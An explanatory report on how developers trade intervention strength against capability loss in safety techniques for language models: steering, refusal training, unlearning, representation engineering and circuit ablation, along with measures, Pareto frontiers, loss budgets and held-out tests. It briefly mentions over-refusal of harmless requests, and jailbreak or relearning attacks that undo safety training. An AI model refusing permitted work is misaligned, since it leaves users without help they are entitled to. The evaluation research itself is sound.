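# Trading intervention strength against capability loss in AI safety techniques

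## Five ways to change a model, and how strength is traded against damage

Developers rarely release a large language model straight after its initial training. They first apply other techniques to make it safer. For example, they may train it to flatter users less or refuse to help with crimes, or remove its knowledge of how to culture a dangerous virus. Most of these techniques have an adjustable intervention strength, which is how hard the technique is applied. Increasing it usually produces more of the intended change, called the target effect, but also tends to damage abilities that developers didn't mean to change.

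Capability loss is the drop, relative to the unmodified model, in abilities that the intervention was not meant to change, such as arithmetic or general knowledge. Side effects is a broader term for all unintended changes, including some that no knowledge test would detect. In an example from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), making a model more concise can also make it seem less expert.

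### Activations, weights and fine-tuning

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, each of which transforms them, and the model uses the final result to compute a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the intermediate numbers, which the model computes anew for each prompt. Weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns its input into its output. They are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt.

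*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to intervene inside models, describes each layer as two blocks. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to this total, a researcher can add or remove a term without rebuilding the rest.

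Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The developer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model does the wrong thing, and an algorithm changes the weights a little at each step to reduce the loss. The new weights then apply to every prompt.

### The five techniques

Activation steering changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, studies a common version, contrastive activation addition. It starts from prompts with two opposite answers each, say one that flatters the user and one that does not. For each pair the researcher records the activations at one layer and subtracts one set from the other. The average of these differences is the steering vector *v*. While the model runs, the researcher adds the vector to the activations *x*:

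*x*′ = *x* + α*v*

The coefficient α is the intervention strength. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. The aim is to change a tendency, and Raj's seven tendencies include sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. The formula has no term to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. A large α may push activations out of the region they normally occupy, which is how *Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage.

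Refusal training changes the model's weights. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests and answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 harmful prompts and 20,000 ordinary examples. The developer may add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own responses refuse correctly. More training steps make the intervention stronger, and a different mix of data may do the same. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares saved stages of training by their safety and their over-refusal. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues give the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

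A model trained to refuse should decline risky requests, but it retains the information it withholds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a successor to refusal training that OpenAI used in GPT-5. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a safe, general answer to a risky question can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal.

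Unlearning goes after the knowledge itself. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define it by two sets of data. The forget set holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set holds the data on which the model should stay as it was. Ideally one would train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. That costs far too much for a large model, so developers mostly approximate it by fine-tuning the model they have. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the usual loss as

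*L* = *L*<sub>f</sub> + λ*L*<sub>r</sub>

In its simplest form, the forgetting term *L*<sub>f</sub> is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the text of the forget set less probable. The retaining term *L*<sub>r</sub> penalises poor performance, or any change in output, on the retain set. The intervention gets stronger with more training steps but weaker with a larger λ, which protects the retain set more. On a plot with λ along its axis, the intervention is therefore strongest where λ is smallest.

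Much unlearning research began with privacy and copyright. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) applied it to hazardous knowledge, which they measured with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, cyber and chemical security. They argue for removing the knowledge rather than relying on refusal, because an attacker who talks a model out of refusing still gains little if the knowledge is gone.

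Representation engineering also fine-tunes the weights, but with a loss on the model's internal activations instead of its output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) trains a copy of the model with small trainable additions and compares it with the frozen original on the same harmful text. One loss term falls as the copy's activations turn away from the original's, and reaches zero when the two are at right angles. Another term keeps the copy's activations on a retain set close to their old values. The strength of the intervention depends on the balance between the two terms and the number of training steps. Zou and colleagues start with all the weight on the first term and gradually shift it until the two are equal. The copy should then be unable to complete a harmful answer, whichever prompt elicited it.

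Circuit ablation cuts connections between a model's components. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) treats a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the output, the feed-forward blocks and the attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block). Each edge carries one node's output to another, and a circuit is the part of the graph responsible for some behaviour. Ablating an edge makes the receiving node compute as though the sender's output were zero, or were its average over the training data. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 11,611 edges in this scheme. Li, Davies and Nadeau gave each edge a value between 0 (cut) and 1 (kept), trained these values so that the model would do badly on toxic text and well on ordinary text, and then rounded them to 0 or 1. One version cut 12 edges. The edges are chosen beforehand and cut as the model runs, whereas pruning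 permanently deletes weights. Strength is the number of edges cut or the share of weights removed.

### Blurred borders and confusing names

Some methods fit more than one of the categories above. Li, Pan and colleagues designed their method for unlearning, but it works by pushing activations on hazardous text along a chosen direction, so it is also representation engineering. They call it CUT; later surveys cite the same paper for RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes towards a fixed random direction. Ren and colleagues classify fine-tuning on refusals, redirecting activations and pruning as unlearning methods that suppress knowledge without removing it. Changing activations can also amount to changing weights. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that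 adding a steering vector to the activations of a feed-forward layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias term, which is part of the weights.

The terminology is also inconsistent. Wehner and colleagues use "representation engineering" for any manipulation of a model's internal representations, whether at run time or by training, and note that others call the field activation steering. Zhang and colleagues use "steering" for every intervention in their survey, including fine-tuning. The circuit breakers of Zou and colleagues do not ablate circuits, although the similarly named *Circuit Breaking* does.

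From here on, "steering" means an intervention that acts while the model runs, and "representation engineering" means training weights with a loss on internal activations. RMU and circuit breakers therefore count as representation engineering, regardless of their intended purpose.

### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose a developer wants a model to correct users' factual mistakes more often, and tries a steering vector at four coefficients. The numbers are invented.

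| Coefficient | Target effect (rise in share of mistakes corrected) | Capability loss (drop in test accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 1 point |
| 2 | 45 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 60 points | 9 points |
| 4 | 50 points | 20 points |

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and strictly better on at least one. Coefficient 3 dominates coefficient 4 because it brings more corrections with less damage. At 4, the model's prose starts to become incoherent and it makes fewer corrections. None of the other three results dominates another, because each increase in the coefficient brings both more corrections and more damage. The frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of available results that no other dominates. Here it consists of coefficients 1, 2 and 3, together with the unmodified model, which is at zero on both measures.

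Coefficient 4 is a bad choice whatever the developer cares about. Choosing among the rest requires a loss budget, which is the largest capability loss that the evaluator accepts, fixed before choosing a setting. With a budget of 5 points, the evaluator chooses coefficient 2, and with a budget of 10, coefficient 3. The chosen setting is called the operating point. Raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 adds 25 points of effect and 2 points of loss, while raising it from 2 to 3 adds only 15 points of effect and 6 points of loss.

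Authors use "the frontier" for at least three different things. One is a sweep curve, which joins the results of varying one setting while holding everything else fixed. In the example, that curve runs through all four points, including the dominated one.

Sometimes they mean the best curve a method can reach after its other choices are tuned too, such as the layer for a steering vector or the data for unlearning. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning*, where they argue that a better choice of forget and retain sets moves the curve outward without changing the unlearning algorithm. Raj's frontier falls in between. Raj picks the layer by its effect on behaviour alone, then takes the coefficient with the largest gain within each loss budget. Another layer might give the same gain with less loss,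 but this procedure would not find it.

"The frontier" can also mean the best results of all known methods pooled together. When Zou and colleagues write of advancing the frontier of capability versus harmlessness, they are making a claim about the field. That claim requires comparison with strong alternatives, including simple ones. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods with asking for the behaviour in the prompt, and no steering method in it dominates prompting once a broad range of side effects counts. The claim also requires equal effort in tuning each method, because comparing the tuned curve of a new method with a single sweep of an old one mostly measures the effect of tuning.

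### Three questions, and why one plot cannot answer them

Anyone running or judging such an evaluation faces three questions: how to measure the trade-off between target effect and capability loss, which technique gets the most effect for a given loss, and whether a good position on the frontier predicts robustness. Robustness means how much of the target effect remains when someone tries to undo it through prompts, activations or weights. In a relearning attack, for example, someone briefly fine-tunes the model to try to restore a removed ability or behaviour.

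Putting all five techniques on one plot would not show which is best, because they aim at different things. The questions in the WMDP benchmark have four options each, so guessing scores about 25 percent, and a model that starts at 60 percent can lose about 35 points before it does no better than guessing. There is no common scale for comparing that loss of accuracy with a 35-point rise in refusals or a 35-point fall in flattery.

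The methods also differ in the kind of damage they do. Unlearning virology can remove knowledge of related biology, while refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A general knowledge test might detect some of the lost biology but none of the unnecessary refusals, so refusal training would appear to do little damage.

Two models can show the same target effect but retain different amounts of the unwanted knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) separates three levels of unlearning. At the lowest, the model stops producing the unwanted content under ordinary prompts. In the middle, the knowledge is weaker inside the model but not gone. At the highest, the model behaves like one that never saw the forget set. Achieving this remains an open problem for large models. A model that has lost the knowledge and one that only suppresses it can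 give the same answers to ordinary prompts, and so occupy the same point on a plot, but an attacker would soon be able to tell them apart.

Two techniques can be compared on the same plot when they have the same target and are evaluated with the same prompts, grading and capability tests. Refusal training and circuit breakers, for example, can be compared when both are tested on the same list of harmful requests. A steering vector that reduces flattery can't be compared this way with unlearning that removes virology knowledge, because their targets differ.

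## Choosing measures of the intended change and of the damage

Before plotting a frontier, an evaluator has to decide what each axis measures. A poor choice can make a broken model look safe, or hide damage that any user would notice.

### Measuring the target effect

For steering, the measure that needs the fewest resources is a two-way choice. The evaluator gives the model a question with two possible answers, A and B, and compares the probability of the wanted letter with and without steering. The model writes no text, so the test is fast and needs no judge.

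One weakness is that steering may push the model towards an answer letter rather than what the letter stands for. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from three-way questions about social norms, in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. A vector that captured the meaning of "expected" should have pushed the model towards its new letter. Under all five reassignments, the vectors pushed the model more strongly towards the old letters than towards the right meanings, and under two of them they pushed it away from the right meanings. On a different set of moral judgements, however, the vectors mostly followed the meaning.

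A two-way choice also doesn't show what the model would write. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for two Llama 2 models on both two-way choices and free text. The refusal vector made the refusing option much more probable but produced no more refusal in free text. The sycophancy vector did not raise the two-way score but made the written answers more sycophantic. Raj found that effects carried over to free text for sycophancy, but not reliably for refusal or hallucination. Comparisons between methods may depend less on the format. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), the same way of computing the vector did best on most datasets in both formats. A two-way choice is therefore reasonable for narrowing down candidates, but a claim about behaviour needs to be tested on free text.

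Free text has to be scored by a judge, usually another language model with a grading scale. Judges can be accurate. The scores from the panel of three models that Gao and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.93 with human scores on 180 responses. Judging is harder when the intended change looks like damage. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) left punctuation out of its human study because nobody can tell a text successfully steered towards punctuation marks from a degraded one. The score for the intended change can also fall because the text has broken down. When *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered summaries towards a chosen topic, the topic scores rose up to a strength of 2, but at 5 they fell along with the quality of the writing.

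For refusal training and circuit breakers, the usual measure is the rate of harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. When the requests include tricks, this is called the attack success rate. The measure treats a clear refusal and a string of nonsense alike, since neither helps the attacker. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to give every token the same probability on text it should forget, and the "forgotten" responses are almost always gibberish. A model trained this way could have the same compliance rate as one that refuses politely. The rate also ignores how useful a harmful answer would be.

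For hazardous knowledge, evaluators mostly use accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which they should read relative to chance:

share of the advantage left = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

If a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60 to 32 percent, where chance is 25 percent, it keeps (32 − 25) / (60 − 25), or 20 percent, of its above-chance accuracy. Accuracy far below chance is a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if something in it still distinguishes that answer from the others.

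Even reducing accuracy exactly to chance, 25 percent, may be the wrong goal. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the texts that developers use as the forget set for the WMDP benchmark contain the answers to its questions. For the cybersecurity questions, only 46 percent of the correct answers shared even one long keyword with those texts, and many of those matches were coincidental. A model that had never seen the forget set might still answer many of the questions, so reducing a model's accuracy to chance could remove more than it learned from the forget set. *Position* (2026), an essay on the term "machine unlearning", objects that most studies count any failure to give the answer as forgetting, without comparing the model with one retrained from scratch.

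Scores also depend on how the questions are worded, so *Learning What to Forget* (2026) asks each question in several paraphrases. It uses the worst case for the forget set, since one leaked answer is enough for an attacker, and the average for the retain set, because a paraphrase can lead to a different but equally valid answer.

### Measuring capability loss

No single test covers everything an intervention might damage.

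| Measure | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests such as MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects | Whether the model can still write an answer |
| Mathematics and coding | The model writes a solution, and a program checks the result | Lost factual knowledge |
| Instruction following | A program checks explicit demands, such as a word limit, or a judge decides whether the response fits the request | Wrong facts in a response that fits |
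| Fluency | A judge grades the prose, or a program counts repeated phrases | Fluent falsehoods |
| Perplexity | The modified model assigns probabilities to a fixed text | Errors that build up when the model writes its own text |
| KL divergence | A program compares the token probabilities of the original and modified models | Whether a change is harmful |

Perplexity is exp(−average ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises when damage makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Some authors instead compute the perplexity of text that the steered model wrote, which can mislead because a loop of repeated words is easy to predict and may receive a good score.

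The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. If *P* is the original model's distribution over the next token and *Q* the modified model's, then

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

where the sum runs over all tokens *x*. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the modified model 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.091. It would be zero if nothing had changed. In practice the evaluator averages this value over many positions in many texts.

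"Yes" is still the likelier token in this example, so a test that only checks the top answer would find no change. KL divergence can therefore reveal damage before accuracy falls, but it also rises when the model improves. If the modified model had moved to 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence would be larger, at 0.140, even though "yes" may be correct and the model merely more confident. The value also depends on the order of the distributions. Swapping *P* and *Q* in the first case gives 0.105, so a report should state which order it used.

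KL divergence measures damage only on prompts where the model should have stayed the same. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines retention as keeping the output distribution close to the original outside the forget set and its paraphrases. On the forget set itself, the developer wants a large divergence.

### Where the damage falls

Most evaluations look for damage in unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic after unlearning virology, but abilities close to the target are at greater risk. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions and found the Wikipedia articles nearest to each. They had a language model write about 350,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles, tested eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, and plotted accuracy against distance from the target.

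All eight methods reduced accuracy most near the target. For most of them, accuracy recovered with distance, but GradDiff and TAR caused steep losses at every distance. An earlier evaluation of the same models on MMLU had reported minimal loss. MMLU's questions cover many subjects, so few of them fall in the damaged region.

Some of this nearby loss may be unavoidable, since a model can sometimes piece a hazardous fact together from harmless ones. Rinberg and colleagues therefore do not prescribe an ideal curve. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which neighbouring subjects the model must still know, such as vaccine biology or food hygiene. On the other axis, accuracy fell much further on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics, which suggests that the methods suppressed particular wordings more than the underlying knowledge.

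An intervention can also damage safety behaviours it wasn't meant to change. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made models comply with more harmful requests, while steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them comply with fewer. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), changing refusal shifted many other behaviours, and reducing one form of bias could worsen another. These effects depended on the combination of model, method and behaviour, so results from one model don't reliably predict results for another. Because steering can have these effects, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* includes jailbreaks, false refusals, bias and truthfulness among the side effects it measures.

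### How good scores can hide a broken model

Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model to forget facts about invented authors by reversing the ordinary training loss. When asked about the professions of one author's parents, the model repeated "always" until it reached its length limit. Its scores for the probability of the right answer, word overlap with that answer, and preference for it over false answers were all 0.00, a perfect result on a forgetting test. The same scores can also mislead by dropping when a model still knows the fact. Asked which language an author wrote in, another model replied "She mainly writes in English" instead of giving the original sentence, and its word overlap fell from 1.00 to 0.20.

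Multiple-choice tests don't catch the collapse either. A model that always answers D will score about 25 percent if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, the same as a model that lacks the knowledge. The remedy is to grade fluency on the forget set as well as elsewhere. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) separates lost knowledge from lost fluency in its definitions. The tokens that carry the fact should become improbable, while those that carry the grammar should stay about as probable as before.

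On the capability axis, multiple-choice scores can stay high while the model loses the ability to write answers. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which lowers the probability of text in the forget set. These are their results on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Test | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice (lower is better) | 36% | 32% |
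| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| GSM8K, written solutions to school mathematics | 0% | 90% |
| IFEval, explicit instructions | 14% | 45% |

An evaluator who ran only the first two tests would have called the methods nearly equal.

In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B. They were studying compression, but pruning for safety also removes weights. Before pruning, the model could say when the Azores were discovered. Afterwards it wrote a wrong answer but still picked the right one from a list. In cases like this, the first token of the correct answer had typically slipped from first place to third or fourth in the model's ranking. As a share of the accuracy each format had to lose, written answers lost 21 percent and multiple choice lost 5 percent. This also matters for measuring the intended change, because an answer that has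 slipped only a few places is easy to recover. When Wen and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, the correct one appeared almost as often as before pruning.

Averages also hide damage that is concentrated in one area. The same pruning lowered written accuracy by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. If one of ten abilities falls by 50 points and the others don't change, the average falls by only 5, which many evaluators would accept. Reporting the largest loss alongside the average reveals such damage, although with many small tests the largest loss is partly noise.

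### Composite scores

Some benchmarks combine several measures into one number. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of making a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. A language model grades each response 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the request, and whether it is fluent. The fluency judge reads only the response, so a missing concept can't influence its grade. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

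score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of grades 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, compared with an ordinary average of 1.67. For grades of 2, 2 and 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the score is set to 0. This is useful because an unmodified model that writes well but never mentions the concept gets these grades, and an ordinary average would give it 1.33, possibly more than a steered model that partly succeeds.

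The score depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging over responses. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean for each response and then averages the results, while *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) averages each grade over responses first. Suppose one response has grades of 0, 2 and 2 and another has grades of 2, 2 and 0. Neither is a success, and the first method gives a score of 0. The second method averages the grades to 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

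The choice of zero point also affects a combined score. *CRISP* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of forgetting, retained accuracy, MMLU, fluency and concept grades, where forgetting is 100 minus the accuracy on the forget set. A model at chance on four-option questions therefore gets 75 for forgetting, and it can score higher by avoiding right answers. On MMLU, guessing gives a score of 25. Rescaling both measures relative to chance would solve this.

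Other composites are the weighted mean, in which the evaluator decides how much each measure counts, and the minimum, which keeps only the worst score. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two methods have these invented scores out of 100, where higher is better:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Target effect | 95 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 95 | 75 |
| Fluency | 50 | 75 |
| Ordinary mean | **80** | 75 |
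| Weighted mean, with fluency counting for half | 72.5 | **75** |
| Harmonic mean | 73.1 | **75** |
| Minimum | 50 | **75** |

A wins on the ordinary mean, and B wins under every other rule. If A's fluency were 60, its harmonic mean would be 79.5, and A would win on that as well but still lose on the minimum. None of these rules is correct in general. A weighted mean is suitable when a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another, and a minimum is suitable when every ability must be preserved.

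A composite score also mixes the target effect with the damage, so it can't show the frontier between them. A test of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, measured them separately. The tool takes a short description, such as "be more creative", and adjusts internal features of the model to match. The test covered ten such goals, with 30 prompts each, on two Llama models. A language model graded behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5, with 3 on the behaviour scale meaning no change. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, while a plain instruction in the prompt left coherence intact and changed behaviour more.

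Using both together produced the strongest behaviour but did not remove the loss of coherence. Neither the combination nor the plain instruction was better on both measures, so their ranking on a composite score would have depended on its weights. The coherence grade did not separate logic from fluency, and the test did not measure knowledge or mathematics.

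## Drawing the frontier: strength sweeps, loss budgets and held-out tests

The order of steps matters when drawing a frontier. After choosing the measures, the evaluator picks a grid of strengths, puts them in comparable units, and measures target effect and capability loss at each one. A loss budget, fixed before anyone looks at the results, determines which setting to select. The evaluator then freezes that setting and tests it once more on new data. Raj followed all these steps with contrastive activation addition on four models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

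### Choosing the strengths

The grid should run from a strength that barely changes the model to one that is plainly too high. It can't be too coarse, because the effect doesn't always grow with strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified language model that as the steering coefficient rises, the probability of most tokens climbs to a single peak and then falls. The peak comes at a different coefficient in each context. The paper also tests its predictions on eleven real models. If the largest coefficient in a grid gives the largest effect, the peak may lie beyond the grid.

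Raj used nine coefficients, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, so that each vector could push towards a behaviour or away from it. A fixed grid like this takes little compute for steering, since each new coefficient only means running the model again. Unlearning needs a new training run for most settings, and the useful range differs between methods. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, started from each method's published settings and extended the ranges in both directions until one end hardly altered the model and the other reached the intended level of forgetting. They added values in between wherever a small change in a setting had a sharp effect. Saving copies of the model during training gives extra points for little extra compute. On one benchmark, they evaluated a copy every 25 steps.

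### Putting strength in comparable units

A coefficient of 2 means little by itself. The norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the typical norm of a model's activations varies between layers and between models. Adding the same vector can therefore be a slight nudge at one layer and an overwhelming push at another. Raj reports a relative strength alongside each coefficient:

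η = |α| ‖*v*‖ / *r*

Here ‖*v*‖ is the norm of the steering vector, and *r* is the average norm of the unmodified model's activations at the same layer. Suppose *v* has a norm of 5 and α is 2, so the added vector has a norm of 10. The relative strength is then 0.2 at a layer where activations have an average norm of 50, but 0.05 where the average is 200. Raj also rescales the vectors for all seven behaviours at a layer to the same norm, so that a given coefficient adds a vector of the same norm for every behaviour.

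*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the added vector to each token's own activation instead of to an average, and sweeps the ratio between the two from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At a given ratio, every token therefore gets the same proportional push, while Raj's definition gives a proportionally larger push to tokens with unusually small activations.

Some steering methods rotate the activations by an angle or blend them with an altered version instead of adding a vector. Angles and blending weights don't convert into η, and neither does a number of training steps. An evaluator can still compare the capability loss of two methods at the same target effect, because strength isn't on either axis of the frontier. Comparable units mainly help with carrying a setting over to another layer or model.

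### Selecting a setting within a loss budget

The evaluator asks the unmodified model the same questions as the modified model at every strength, so each question has a result from before and after the modification. Raj used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in the change in accuracy. A program draws questions at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, keeping each question's two results together, and then computes the change in accuracy. It repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of these changes form a confidence interval, and the lower end is the lower confidence bound. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that computes such intervals and runs paired significance tests.

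Raj protected three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. A coefficient is acceptable at a budget ε if

min<sub>*k*</sub> *L*<sub>*k*</sub>(α) ≥ −ε

where *L*<sub>*k*</sub>(α) is the lower confidence bound on the change in test *k*. In words, the worst of the three lower bounds must be no further below zero than the budget. Among the acceptable coefficients, Raj takes the one with the largest gain in the target behaviour. If none is both acceptable and useful, the rule keeps the unmodified model. Raj applied it with budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

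The table below applies the rule to four invented strengths. The test columns give the measured change in points, with the lower bound in brackets.

| Relative strength | Gain in target behaviour | Knowledge | Science | Common sense | Worst lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | −0.1 (−0.8) | +0.1 (−0.6) | 0.0 (−0.7) | −0.8 |
| 0.10 | 12 | −0.3 (−1.4) | 0.0 (−1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5) | −1.5 |
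| 0.15 | 19 | −1.0 (−2.4) | −0.5 (−1.8) | −1.5 (−2.9) | −2.9 |
| 0.20 | 22 | −1.6 (−3.2) | −0.9 (−2.4) | −3.4 (−5.2) | −5.2 |

With a loss budget of 1 point, only the weakest setting is acceptable, for a gain of 5. With a budget of 3 points, the evaluator selects 0.15, for a gain of 19. With a budget of 5 points, the evaluator still selects 0.15, because the loss at 0.20 exceeds the budget by 0.2 points.

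Less careful rules would have accepted more settings. The average measured loss at 0.20 is about 2 points, so a rule based on averages would have accepted it even with a budget of 3. A rule that used the measured changes but ignored the bounds would have accepted 0.10 with a budget of 1. Using the lower bound means accepting an intervention only when there is evidence that its loss is within budget, and a small test that is too noisy to detect damage doesn't provide that evidence.

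All of this depends on the evaluator fixing the loss budget before seeing the table. An evaluator who has already seen it can always find a reason why 5.2 points is a sensible limit. Declaring a limit in advance is rare, at least in the neighbouring field of model compression, where developers shrink a model and report that it performs as well as before. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 such claims from papers, model cards and vendors' documentation, and found none with a predeclared threshold for a negligible difference.

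### Freezing the setting and testing it on new data

The setting that scores best during selection usually does so partly by chance, because selection favours settings whose measured gain is a little too high or whose measured loss is a little too low. The evaluator therefore needs test questions that were not used to build the vector or to choose the layer and coefficient. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to select the layer and coefficient, and 300 for the final test. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction or shutdown, the corresponding numbers were only 204, 68 and 68. The three capability tests also had separate selection and held-out questions.

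Suppose the evaluator in the invented example retests the strength of 0.15, and the lower bound for common sense comes out at −3.3. The setting has failed its budget of 3 points. Testing 0.10 on the same held-out questions would make those questions part of the selection, so the evaluator can honestly only report the failure or collect a third set of questions. Failures like this are to be expected, because the rule picks the setting with the largest gain, and its loss tends to be close to the limit. An evaluator who wants a claim of 3 points to pass the held-out test could select with a budget of 2.

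The scoring also has to stay fixed. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from a model's output. When Singh rescored the same outputs from one model with a different extraction program, the reported accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent.

Unlearning methods are often tested on the same forget and retain sets used to train them. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can make a method look better than it is in models that take both images and text. After unlearning, models were less accurate on the training images of forgotten subjects than on new images of them, and more accurate on the training images of retained subjects than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the questions named the subject in text, and Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training data may be adequate when the target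 is an exact string such as a password.

### How Raj's selected settings held up

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions make 56 combinations. Raj counted a selected setting as surviving if, on the held-out data, the lower confidence bound on its behavioural gain was above zero and it passed the capability rule again at the same budget.

| Loss budget | Combinations with a nonzero setting | Settings that survived | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
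|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

The last column is more useful for deciding whether to try steering at all. With a budget of 1 point, the rule kept the unmodified model in 32 of the 56 combinations, and most of the settings it did select failed later. Raising the budget from 1 point to 3 made most of the usable settings available, and raising it to 5 added few.

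Settings that failed on new data usually did so by exceeding the capability limit, not by losing their behavioural gain. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 settings kept their gain, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Across the 109 different nonzero settings that Raj selected at any budget, the gain averaged 12.5 points on the selection data and 12.4 on the held-out data, and the settings ranked in nearly the same order on both (rank correlation 0.945). Results varied by model. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings passed the held-out test and none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14 passing, and Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14.

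A steering vector might change behaviour only because any large disturbance would. To check this, Raj replaced each vector with 20 random directions of the same norm, and then with 20 vectors built from the same examples but with the two answers swapped at random in about half the pairs. A third control used random directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, measured by KL divergence. All three controls had average gains close to zero. The real vectors beat nearly all of the random directions of equal norm. The shuffled vectors were harder to beat. The real vector's gain was above their 97.5th percentile in 72.5 percent of the 109 settings, though that percentile is a rough estimate because each setting had only 20 shuffled vectors.

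The budget limited losses only on the tests it covered. Raj took the settings selected under the 3-point budget and ran two tests that were not used in the selection. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the budget. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63 percent, and it rose more at higher relative strengths, with a rank correlation of 0.819. The GSM8K result needs some caution because Raj used only 64 questions, so each answer is worth about 1.6 points. Only 14 of the 56 combinations had a confidence interval entirely below zero. The average over all 56 is more reliable, but every combination was tested on the same 64 questions. Even so, a written mathematics test would have been an obvious addition to the budget, since its three tests all ask the model to choose among given answers.

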